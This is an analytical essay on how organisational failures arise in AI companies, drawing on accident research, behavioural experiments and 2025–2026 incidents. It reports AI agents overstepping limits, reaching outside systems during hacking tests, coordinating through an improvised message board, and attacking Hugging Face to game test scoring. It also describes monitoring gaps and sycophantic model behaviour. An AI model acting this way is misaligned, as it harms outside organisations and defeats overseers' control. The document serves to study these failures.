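Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind the *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and 737 MAX accidents, and argue that all four now operate inside frontier AI companies. Production pressure comes from competition between companies and between countries. Companies gain false assurance from past success when a model passes its tests and nothing terrible happens after its release. Structural secrecy keeps safety researchers' concerns from influencing launches. Independent oversight is weak because the companies write, run and enforce most of their own safety tests, much as Boeing staff certified the company's aircraft.

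The paper's most worrying claim is that a company can complete every safety procedure and still drift towards disaster. The *Challenger* accident supports this, since NASA reviewed the O-ring erosion and accepted it instead of stopping it. The evidence on AI companies is much weaker, consisting largely of public resignations, policy changes and models that misbehave after passing tests. Barkett and colleagues admit that companies that were learning and adapting might leave the same evidence.

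*Unsafe at any AUC*, also from 2026, draws six lessons from past disasters. Organisations underestimate risks, reward growth over caution, rush constantly, suppress bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe system, and push responsibility onto operators and users. One of its examples is Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk staff ran a test showing that rising interest rates could do serious damage, and then changed the assumptions in their model. About two and a half years later, rates had risen and the bank collapsed.

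The two papers disagree about which dangers matter. Barkett and colleagues worry about future catastrophes and cite evidence that advanced models scheme. *Unsafe at any AUC* rejects questions about risk "from AI" itself or from hypothetical inventions, arguing that they distract from harms from current systems, such as a hospital algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs.

Past accidents can't settle this disagreement, because they show how organisations handle danger, not what future AI systems will be able to do. But *Unsafe at any AUC* recommends an approach to safety that includes looking for hazards before they cause any loss, so the fact that something has never happened is a poor reason to ignore it. The breach of Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 also makes it harder to separate present dangers from hypothetical ones.

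### How far the analogy holds

Because accident reports cover only disasters, they can't show how often drift leads to one. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 organisations that run dangerous technologies, ten have disasters, and investigators find drift in eight of the ten. The ten reports would be the same whether 800 of the 1,000 organisations were drifting or only 200. If 800 were drifting, disasters struck 1 per cent of them and 1 per cent of the others, so drift made no difference. If 200 were drifting, disasters struck 4 per cent of them and 0.25 per cent of the others, so disaster was 16 times as likely with drift.

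Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found normalisation of deviance in every industry it covered, from healthcare to rail, which suggests the process is common. The more common it is, the less we can learn about the danger in any one company by finding it there. The same problem applies to Vaughan's research, because she found "acceptable risk" on the charts for other shuttle parts too, and most of those parts never caused the loss of a shuttle. La Porte studied successful organisations instead, but some of them may only have been lucky. Sagan's search for near misses partly avoids both problems, but it requires access to internal records that AI companies rarely give.

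Another difficulty is that deviance requires a norm. NASA knew that O-rings should not erode, and its engineers could measure the erosion. AI companies have no comparable standard for how often a model may deceive its testers, or how much of its reasoning they must be able to follow. Barkett and colleagues point out that in such a young industry, whatever companies do becomes the standard. This may be more dangerous than drift, but it is a different process, because drift involves people getting used to breaking an existing rule.

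Vaughan's idea fits best where a company has written its own rules, as in a safety framework. Even then, a company that relaxes a rule may have learned that the danger was smaller than it thought. Barkett and colleagues suggest checking whether such changes follow new safety findings, which would point to learning, or competitive events, which would point to normalisation. The test is useful, but a rival's launch can also provide evidence about safety. If a rival releases a similar model and nothing bad happens, a company might reasonably worry less about its own, or it might be mistaking a lack of accidents so far for safety, as NASA did.

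AI companies also know far more about this kind of failure than NASA did in 1986. They employ safety researchers, and many of their leaders talk about the risks in public. The *Columbia* accident suggests that such knowledge is not enough to prevent a repeat. After the official report came out, a woman at a NASA lunch told Vaughan in tears, "I can't believe we did this again." But knowledge does affect how we should judge the people in charge. Mulloy could honestly say that he had followed the rules and trusted the process. Leaders have less of an excuse if they have read about *Challenger* and see staff struggling to prove that a model is unsafe instead of having to show that it is safe.

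## Experiments with people and with groups of AI agents

In a laboratory, researchers can repeat a decision with one condition changed, which lets them separate causes that are mixed together in accident reports. They can't do this with a real event, such as by rerunning the night before the *Challenger* launch without the pressure to fly. Economists have used such experiments to study the effects of competition, group decisions, delegation and ignorance, usually by offering people money to do something that harms someone else.

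### Trading over the life of a mouse

In 2013 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people in Bonn €10 to let a laboratory kill a mouse. The deaths were real, but participants learned only afterwards that these were surplus mice the laboratory would have killed anyway. Of 124 people who decided alone, 57 (46 per cent) took the money. Other participants bargained in pairs, as seller and buyer, over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Of 36 sellers, 26 (72 per cent) were willing to accept €10 or less.

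In a larger market with nine sellers and seven buyers, 76 per cent of sellers accepted €10 or less for a mouse's life, according to Common Cause Foundation's *The Mouse Paradigm*. Falk and Szech wrote that the price also fell sharply there, in an abstract quoted in Improbable Research's *Experimentally kill a mouse in/for/because of the market* (2013). They concluded that markets erode moral values.

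Breyer and Weimann (2014) argued in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* that Falk and Szech's results supported the opposite conclusion. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) pointed out in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* that people who decided alone had chosen once, while the traders had played ten rounds and Falk and Szech had classified each seller by the lowest price they would accept in any round.

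Bartling and colleagues ran their own version in Zurich with 666 people. Participants could take a share of 20 Swiss francs, but if they did, the experimenters would not donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery. Some participants traded and others did not, and some decided once while others decided ten times. The table shows how many would give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

| | One round | Ten rounds |
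|---|---|---|
| Without trading | 41% | 69% |
| Trading | 42% | 75% |

Trading made no clear difference, but repetition did. Of the 98 people who decided ten times without trading, 57 changed their price at least once. In their least generous round, 51 of those 57 would give up the donation for 10 francs or less, but in their most generous round only 24 would. Bartling and colleagues suggested that people may treat one good decision as permission for a worse one later.

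Staff at AI companies also face similar decisions repeatedly. An engineer with a one in ten chance of giving way to pressure on each launch has a 65 per cent chance of doing so at least once in ten launches. Even if she behaves well nearly every time, she might still approve a launch that causes harm.

### Forty-five experiments on competition

The dispute about the mice shows how much a result can depend on the details of one experiment. To avoid this problem, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, asked many research teams to test the same question independently. Each team designed an online experiment that compared people who competed with people who did not. Huber and colleagues received 95 designs, chose 50 at random and ran the 45 whose teams delivered working software. A total of 18,123 people took part, about 400 in each experiment.

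The teams defined competition and morality very differently. In one design, people solved puzzles and reported their own scores, earning 10 pence per correct answer. Those in the competitive group also won 70 pence if they reported a higher score than a rival, so they had more to gain by lying. In another, the person who did best at a dull computer task won £10, and everyone then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity. A third team awarded symbolic medals and then let people add to or reduce one another's money.

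Huber and colleagues expressed each result as Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of people's behaviour. A negative number means competition made people behave worse. The average was −0.086, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.144 to −0.027. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. If behaviour follows a bell curve, an effect of −0.086 means that a randomly chosen competitor behaves worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if competition had no effect.

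The results varied much more than chance would explain. Seven of the 45 experiments found some evidence that competition made behaviour worse, two found some evidence that it made behaviour better, and 36 found neither. Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effect has a standard deviation of 0.169 across designs, about twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about 30 per cent of such designs and worsen it by more than 0.2 in about 25 per cent.

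A single experiment is therefore weak evidence about competition in general. A team that ran one of these designs could expect a result between −0.477 and 0.308. Recruiting a very large number of people would narrow that range only to between −0.415 and 0.246, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of design. On the same scale, the difference between Falk and Szech's sellers and the people who decided alone is about 0.54, roughly six times the average effect that Huber and colleagues found.

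Huber and colleagues could explain little of the variation in results between designs. The kind of moral behaviour involved, whether winners received money, and whether bad behaviour helped people win together accounted for only about 6 per cent of it. The last of these matters most for AI companies, because a developer that skips safety tests may finish sooner. Bad behaviour helped people win in 26 of the designs. Huber and colleagues found no clear sign that competition did more harm in those designs than in the others, but with so few designs they could easily have missed a difference.

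Even the small average effect depends somewhat on which experiments are included. The half of the designs that other teams rated more highly showed no clear effect when analyzed separately. In four experiments, people may have dropped out of the competitive and non-competitive groups at different rates, and excluding those four shrinks the average to −0.066.

These results count against the claim that competition generally makes people much less moral, but the race models don't depend on that claim. In those models, a team's values stay the same, and it takes fewer precautions because a careful team is more likely to lose. Competition can also drive careful companies out of business, which could not happen in experiments where researchers randomly assigned people to compete.

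A small average shift can also have a larger effect on extreme behaviour. Suppose that only people at least two standard deviations worse than average would hide a dangerous test result. On a bell curve, a shift of 0.086 standard deviations would raise their share from 2.3 to 2.8 per cent, an increase of about a fifth. Because the effect depends so much on the setting, competition between AI companies may do far more harm than the average, or none. Showing that it does a lot of harm would require evidence from the companies themselves.

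### When somebody else will probably do it

*Organizations, Diffused Pivotality and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk and Szech) used the mice again to study whether an organisation's design affects how morally people behave. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) expanded the study, with 128 people in groups of eight and eight mice per group. Each person could take €10 or refuse it, without knowing what the others chose. If even one person took the money, all eight of the group's mice died.

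In these groups, 58.6 per cent of people took the money, and every mouse in all 16 groups died. Among people who decided alone about one mouse, 46.0 per cent took the money. The 2013 study reported the same result for people deciding alone, 57 out of 124, so the two studies probably share a comparison group.

The rule caused most of those extra deaths. If people in groups had refused as often as people on their own, 54 per cent of the time, all eight would have refused in only 0.7 per cent of groups, and almost all the mice would still have died. Under the opposite rule, where the mice died only if all eight people agreed, people's actual choices would have killed about 1.4 per cent of them.

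In an experiment from Kuang, Dana and Weber's *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, described in Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), participants could keep $6 and give another person $1, or keep $5 and give that person $5. Most people who decided alone chose the equal split. When two people decided and the selfish split needed both their votes, each was much more likely to vote for it than someone deciding alone was to choose it.

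If an AI company lets any one reviewer stop a launch, each reviewer may therefore object less often. The rule can still prevent harm. Suppose sharing a decision raised each of two people's chance of choosing selfishly from 30 to 50 per cent. If they chose independently, both would choose selfishly only 25 per cent of the time, less often than one person deciding alone.

Falk and colleagues also asked participants how likely they were to be pivotal, meaning that all seven others had refused the money. The less likely people thought this was, the more often they took the money. Most people greatly overestimated the chance. Half put it above 10 per cent, but it was about 0.2 per cent given how people actually chose. With more accurate beliefs, participants would probably have taken the money more often.

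A second experiment replaced the mice with a donation to children with cancer. Of the people who decided alone, 39.7 per cent took the money, compared with 58.3 per cent of those in groups. When the people in groups played again after learning that somebody in their group had destroyed the donation, 70.8 per cent took the money. The share hardly changed among people who decided alone.

In another version, 240 people chose one after another, knowing what those before them had done. About 32 per cent took the money while the donation was still intact, and about 95 per cent did once somebody had destroyed it. The replaceability argument was correct for the players who came after that, because refusing could no longer help anyone. An engineer has a much harder time knowing whether her refusal would make a difference, and she usually can't see whether the colleagues she expects to replace her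 would agree to do the work.

In the mouse experiment, about 18 per cent of those who put their chance of changing the outcome at zero still refused. If such people are also more likely to turn down jobs at AI companies or resign from them, the staff who remain will respond more strongly to the replaceability argument than these volunteers did.

### Passing on the decision, or avoiding the facts

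People can also avoid blame by letting somebody else decide. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) studied this with groups of four. The first player could give everyone 5 points, or give 9 points each to himself and the second player and 1 point each to the other two. He could also leave the choice to the second player, who would gain just as much from the unfair split. One of the other two could then give up 1 point to take up to 7 points away from the other three players.

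When the first player chose the unfair split himself, he lost an average of 4.27 points in punishment. When he left the choice to the second player, who then chose the unfair split, he lost only 1.31 points and the second player lost 3.96. First players seemed to expect this, since 56 per cent delegated when they could be punished, compared with 17 per cent when they could not. In a version with ten rounds, delegation became more common over time, and the players who were treated unfairly never learned to blame the person who had delegated.

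Leaders at an AI company might escape blame in the same way by leaving a launch decision to a committee whose members own shares. A structure that spreads responsibility can therefore be deliberate, so finding one does not rule out the amoral calculator explanation. In this experiment, however, delegation shifted the blame without making the outcome worse. The unfair split happened 39 per cent of the time when first players could delegate and 38 per cent when they could not.

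Blame can even fall on people who had no real choice. In an experiment by Oexl and Grossman (2013), a first player could delegate a decision to an intermediary who could choose only between two unfair outcomes. Participants punished the intermediary more when the first player delegated than when the first player chose an unfair outcome directly. A safety team that can choose only between two inadequate tests may be blamed in a similar way after an accident.

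A person can also make a decision themselves but avoid learning how it will affect others. Kuang and colleagues let participants choose between two payments without knowing which was better for the other person. They could find out for free by clicking a button. Many did not click, and people behaved less generously than when they knew the consequences from the start. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed this in an experiment where even the researchers could not tell who had chosen what.

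The effect depends heavily on what happens if people do nothing. In *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, 45 per cent of participants stayed ignorant when they had to click to learn the consequences. The share was 25 per cent when they had to click either way, and only 3 per cent when they had to click to stay ignorant.

A company that asks its reviewers whether to launch should therefore send their answers to leaders automatically, so that a leader who preferred not to know would have to say so. A leader could still read the objections and launch anyway, but it would be easier to tell afterwards which explanation was right.

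### Organisations made of AI agents

Experiments with AI can keep an agent's character exactly the same while moving it from working alone to working in an organisation, because researchers can give the same model one job or many. This is not possible in experiments with people. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, compared a single AI agent with a team of agents running on the same model, each with its own role.

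The researchers set 12 tasks in which the most profitable answer was harmful. Ten were consulting projects based on cases where US agencies had accused real companies of breaking the law. The other two were software projects. One was a news recommender that could gain views by promoting misinformation. The other was a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging them.

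With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics than single agents. Shen and colleagues gave the example of a bank that wanted to make more money from consumer loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers, because it judged this predatory lending, and suggested financial health programmes instead. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas, offering them loans with automatic refinancing, and minimising attention from regulators. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, and the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

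Another AI model graded the consulting proposals against Anthropic's published principles for Claude, so the ethics score measures how well the agents followed those principles. The grader might have favoured cautious language, but human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also preferred those from single agents, by 0.72 to 0.38. Single agents refused tasks more often, but this explained only about 22 per cent of the gap.

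The agents' messages suggest how the teams went wrong. A manager agent divided the work, and agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not consider the ethics of the whole project. Some agents with broader roles raised concerns by email, but others ignored them and left them out of later emails. In one software run, an agent proposed evaluating the recommender in a way that favoured misinformation. The agent that reviewed the proposal had built a more balanced system, but approved it without pointing out the conflict.

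Shen and colleagues tried 90 consulting teams of 3 to 16 agents, some hierarchical and some flat, with different mixtures of roles. The structure of the team had little effect on ethics. The share of agents that the researchers had instructed to ignore ethics had the largest effect. Dividing the work made a large difference in these experiments, and simply adding reviewers did not close the gap.

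The choice of model mattered much more. The table shows how much lower the teams scored on ethics than single agents, on the scale from 0 to 1.

| | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| News recommender | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |

With the newer model, the gap between single agents and teams almost disappeared in two of the three settings. In the third, the news recommender, both behaved better but the gap stayed the same. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap. One scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and the other struggled to follow the instructions for working in a team. Anthropic has released more capable models since then, and the gap may be different for them.

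These results support part of the structural explanation. None of the agents had a salary, shares or a career to protect, yet dividing the work between them was enough to produce worse proposals. They also show that the members' character matters, since the same kind of organisation behaved much better with a different model in it. A company might reduce some structural problems by hiring or training people who keep the whole project in mind.

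The comparison with human organisations fails in several ways. Agents on a team are copies of one model and tend to share its blind spots, while human colleagues differ in temperament and experience. Each agent knew little beyond its instructions and messages, whereas an engineer at an AI company reads the news, has lunch with people from other teams and can work out what the company is building. She can also resign or talk to a journalist, but she may keep quiet because she fears for her job, a fear an agent has no reason to share.

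The single agent is also an odd comparison, because it could do the whole project itself. No one person could build a frontier AI model, so a company has to divide the work. The experiment therefore can't show how much better a real company would behave if its staff were less specialised. But as AI companies hand more of their own work to AI agents, they may face the same problem among those agents as well as a similar one among their staff.

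### From the laboratory to an AI company

People in these experiments gave up about €20 at most to do the right thing, while an employee at an AI company may have to give up millions of dollars. That could make selfish choices much more common. But the possible harm is also far greater than the death of a mouse or a lost donation, and people may turn down more money if taking it would do more harm. Scaling up the laboratory results therefore can't tell us how often employees would choose selfishly.

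Most participants were also strangers who would never knowingly meet again. Someone who refused the money lost a small sum and went home, but an employee who objects to a launch has to work with the same manager the next day. Colleagues can pressure one another to stay quiet, but they can also share their worries and agree to object together. Falk and colleagues' participants could not do that, so their groups may have behaved worse than a team of friends would.

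Perhaps the most important difference is that people in the laboratory mostly agreed about what was right. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir asked 62 people how others would judge taking 20 francs instead of letting the donation go ahead, and 61 expected others to call it inappropriate. Employees of AI companies disagree about whether their work is harmful, and many think it makes a catastrophe less likely. A safety researcher who takes a well-paid job at an AI company for that reason does not see herself as choosing money over her conscience. None of these experiments tested how competition or working in a group affects someone who believes the profitable choice is also the right one.

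## How particular failures came about inside AI companies

In April 2025 staff at OpenAI had to weigh data showing that users liked a new version of ChatGPT against some testers' feeling that it was slightly "off". Unlike the volunteers in the experiments, they probably didn't see this as a choice between money and conscience, because pleasing users seemed to be the purpose of their work. They released the update, and three days later they began withdrawing it.

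### The update that flattered users

The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI reviewed how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI staff had combined several changes to GPT-4o, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

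The combined model did well on most automated tests, including those of its behaviour. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users, although staff also tested its answers on subjects such as suicide. The small group of ordinary users who tried it seemed to like it. Some experienced testers who had spent time talking to it were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

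People at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers there were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots. But the launch process included no test for sycophancy, so the company's only grounds for holding back the update were testers' impressions. It released the update because users had responded well, and later admitted that "this was the wrong call".

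User trials are bad at detecting this sort of harm. Suppose an update makes one conversation in 20 more pleasant and one in 10,000 seriously harmful. A trial of 10,000 conversations would contain about 500 that were more pleasant and only about one that was seriously harmful, and the person in that conversation might have given it a thumbs-up too.

The structural explanation fits this case best. As in the multitask model, work that people could measure counted for more than work they couldn't. Like Boisjoly before the *Challenger* launch, the testers had a worry they could not quantify. OpenAI has since said that it will block launches over such worries, even when user trials look good.

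Whoever approved the launch knew about the testers' unease, so this was partly a knowing choice. But the testers felt only that something was slightly off, and OpenAI's review contains no sign that anyone warned that people would get hurt. A lack of concern also played some part. OpenAI admitted that the use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus, which may be why staff had not built a test for sycophancy into the launch process.

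This judgement depends almost entirely on OpenAI's own account. The company did not name the people who made the decision, say how many testers had doubts, or explain whether a deadline affected the choice. It also did not estimate how many users the update harmed.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set rules for the company's AI assistant and for chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. The rules allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, to produce false medical information, and to help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, according to the Reuters report in Global News.

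Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role play with children. It told Reuters that these examples "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", PC Gamer reported, but it did not comment on the rule about race.

Structural secrecy can't easily explain this case, because the words were in the document the reviewers approved, and they didn't need to learn anything from another team. Another possible structural explanation is that the lawyers looked for legal risk, the engineers looked for rules they could apply, and each group assumed that somebody else was judging whether the content was acceptable. But that judgement seems to be the chief ethicist's job.

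A letter to Meta from Senator Markey's office pointed out that the company's standards repeatedly gave hypothetical examples of chatbots talking to children, even though Meta supposedly bans children from its platforms. Meta's own explanation would be more convincing if the document had contained only one careless example. Somebody wrote those examples to show other staff what was allowed, so the rule was deliberate at that stage.

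The reviewers may have skimmed the document, read it and seen no serious harm, or seen the harm and accepted it. Drafts and reviewers' comments would help show which happened, especially if they showed that someone had objected and been overruled. Based on Reuters' reporting, a lack of concern seems the most likely explanation, because several departments approved the document and Meta changed it only after a journalist asked about it. But the evidence is thin, and it can't show whether the people who approved the document were indifferent to the danger or hadn't noticed it.

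### OpenAI's test and the break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI has published far more about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Its agents had coordinated through an improvised message board, and they also broke into OpenAI's own systems. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company didn't find out the agents had entered Hugging Face's systems until a week later.

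OpenAI published a technical report in August, along with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The table shows the main decisions by OpenAI's staff. The dates come from the technical report, except for 17 July, which comes from Forlini's article.

| Date | What staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to | OpenAI has described no response |
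| 27 June | A security alert led on-call staff to agents using the message board during a hacking test | They advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of a shared service | They took the service offline and fixed the flaws they had found |
| 7 July | The leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board | The hacking tests resumed |
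| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to the agents' activity | They began stopping the tests and told Hugging Face |

The gap between late May and early July is strong evidence for the structural explanation. A warning existed inside the company, but the people in charge of the response in July didn't have it. They fixed the flaws they knew about, which also wiped the message board, but they didn't realise how much the board mattered. By 8 July the agents had built another one.

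The decision on 27 June is harder to classify. The on-call staff knew about the message board and let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counted this among several warnings the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI has not published the staff's reasons. They may have thought that a hacking test should produce strange behaviour, or been unsure whether they had the authority to stop the test. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about when to escalate a concern, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it, which suggests the old rules were not clear enough.

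The failure only partly resembles normalisation of deviance. Staff saw agents break the rules several times, and nothing terrible happened at first. But different people saw different signs over about six weeks, and there is no evidence that any one group repeatedly reviewed the same problem and accepted more of it each time, as NASA's engineers did.

Monitoring might have prevented the break-in. OpenAI had software that scanned its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It ran this software on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on these tests. When staff later ran the current version on records of the incident, they concluded it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

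OpenAI had deliberately removed some safeguards from the test to measure everything the models could do, knowing that this carried some risk. That purpose does not explain the lack of monitoring, since software that only alerted staff would not have limited what the models could do. Perhaps someone knowingly chose to save money because monitoring these tests was too expensive, or perhaps the failure was structural and each team thought monitoring was another team's job. OpenAI has not said which explanation is correct.

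Lack of concern explains this case less well. People investigated both the June alert and the July outage, and after the break-in OpenAI paused some training, moved staff to security work and accepted significant delays. But OpenAI took these later steps after the danger became public, so they are weaker evidence of how worried its staff had been in June.

Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated. They found that the agents already had answers to the test before they attacked Hugging Face, and that they attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could make their answers look legitimate. According to a summary of their report on beSpacific (2026), three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, and the company gave them about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

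But OpenAI had asked the researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July, starting on the day the tests resumed. That left out the sighting in May, the decision on 27 June and the response to the outage. Their remit also excluded OpenAI's own investigation. Redwood Research noted that the researchers did not see the company's report before publication and were not asked to confirm its claims. Outsiders have therefore examined the agents' decisions in detail, but not the most important decisions by OpenAI's staff.

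One of OpenAI's changes addresses the problem that Thiokol's engineers faced in 1986. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Someone who wants a test to continue therefore has to show that it is safe. If the alert on 27 June had been in the most severe category, the test would probably have stopped, because the alert was real.

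### Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic's staff to begin searching the records of 141,006 of the company's own test runs on 23 July. They stopped all hacking tests the same day. They soon found that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during exercises meant to involve only fictional targets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published a week later, dated the earliest cases to April. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything.

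Irregular, an outside company, had built the tests. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did. According to Anthropic, neither company knew about the mistake until the July search.

According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company typically had 48 to 72 hours to complete its tests, which involved thousands of simulations. Staff normally checked that the name of a fictional target did not belong to a real organisation, but in one case they missed a little-known website. The company also promised a clearer process for agreeing with customers on how each test is set up.

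Anthropic could have caught the problem by reading the records sooner. It monitored some high-risk tests as they happened, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the records afterwards. The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500. A review of a random tenth of all the runs would have had only a 47 per cent chance of including any of the six. The software would then have had to spot the problem among records full of simulated attacks, which Irregular described as finding a needle in "a highly suspicious haystack".

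The structural explanation fits these incidents well. Two companies shared responsibility for a test, and each could easily have assumed that the other had checked that it was sealed. Irregular found that one faulty scenario had affected several of its customers, so the same mistake happened under different leaders. Commercial pressure was not necessary for a related failure. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests, although the institute had given the model internet access on purpose.

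Anthropic also seems to have cared about security. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in April. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams paused most new features. But the company admitted that this effort had overlooked tests, especially those run by outside partners.

Much of the effort protected Anthropic's models, its customers' data and its own computers. The outside tests ran on separate equipment with no access to those things, so they could look like a low priority to anyone thinking about threats to Anthropic. If a test went wrong, people outside the company would suffer most of the damage. Such an externality can shape a company's priorities even if nobody decides that outsiders matter less.

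Anthropic was also under pressure to produce training tasks. By the spring of 2026, its teams were creating tasks faster than its systems could check them. Some tasks rewarded models for cheating. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about such tasks as false alarms, so the flawed tasks stayed in use longer. Anthropic suspects that these flaws contributed to the incidents. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems with more than 10 per cent of them.

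The pressure overwhelmed the checks, but the company's leaders were still able to stop the work while they repaired the checks. The pause also shows that they knew about the problem before July, although they did not know that models had already got into real systems. Anthropic's reviews contain no evidence that anyone knew about an open connection and chose to leave it open.

### Reviews without culprits

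None of the reviews by OpenAI, Anthropic or Irregular blames a particular person. Anthropic wrote that it was following "a blameless postmortem culture", in which engineers examine a failure without looking for someone to punish. This makes sense because employees are more likely to admit a mistake if they expect their managers to thank them for it. The software developer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's long review of the GPT-4o update resembled a good report on a service outage, though he had found the company's first explanation "relatively thin".

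A company that isn't looking for culprits is unlikely to find any, so a blameless review is weak evidence that there were none. Suppose we initially think a failure is equally likely to be structural or to come from a risk that leaders knowingly took. If companies publish blameless reviews after 90 per cent of structural failures and 80 per cent of failures that leaders knowingly risked, reading one should raise our confidence in the structural explanation only from 50 to 53 per cent.

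Companies also have legal reasons to avoid naming anyone, since admitting that a manager had understood the danger and gone ahead could be very expensive. Axios reported that by late August 2026 Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident, and other states had asked the company to preserve documents.

Small differences in wording can matter for the same reason. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that with hindsight some early signs "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary it published the same day, it wrote that they "should have", which, unlike "could have", implies that someone made a mistake.

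A company's first account of a failure can also understate how far its product was at fault. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' behaviour, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind, after further experiments suggested that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. The company regretted making such strong claims based only on what Claude had said it believed.

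Anthropic had also missed a fourth case, from January, which its staff found in August while collecting records for METR. They then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing both corrections, since they made the company look worse. Still, the July account would have remained misleading if nobody had continued the work.

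The same caution should apply to what employees say they believed. Anthropic concluded that a model's statement of its belief was not enough to establish what it believed, and tested that statement by changing the evidence and running the model again. Investigators cannot rerun the on-call staff's decision of 27 June, but they could compare what employees say now with what they wrote at the time. OpenAI published several extracts from its agents' private reasoning but no messages between its employees.

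Anthropic's agreement with METR goes further than OpenAI's did. It covers records from outside the period of the incidents and lets METR speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The first term is eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. If METR asks who was responsible for checking the internet connection, it may be able to say more about the people involved than any company review has.

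### The European Commission's inquiry

Regulators may also be able to obtain internal records. In October 2026 the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside testing and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The office had decided that the documents the companies had published voluntarily were not enough, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

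Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could begin that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. If it finds that a company broke the rules, it can fine the company up to 3 per cent of yearly sales.

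The AI Act may not apply, because it exempts research and both companies' agents broke into outside systems during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers have disputed whether the act covers such failures, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

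An investigation could lead to a company being punished without explaining what happened inside it. The Commission might be able to show that OpenAI assessed the risks badly without knowing why the on-call staff let the test continue. But to tell whether the cause was the company's structure or a knowing choice, it would have to find out whom those staff consulted on 27 June, and what the people who restarted the tests on 7 July had read about the agents' earlier behaviour.

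## What happened to safety commitments under competition

Leaders' messages about a launch usually stay private, but anyone can compare successive versions of a company's safety framework. Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI.

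### Anthropic's promise to pause

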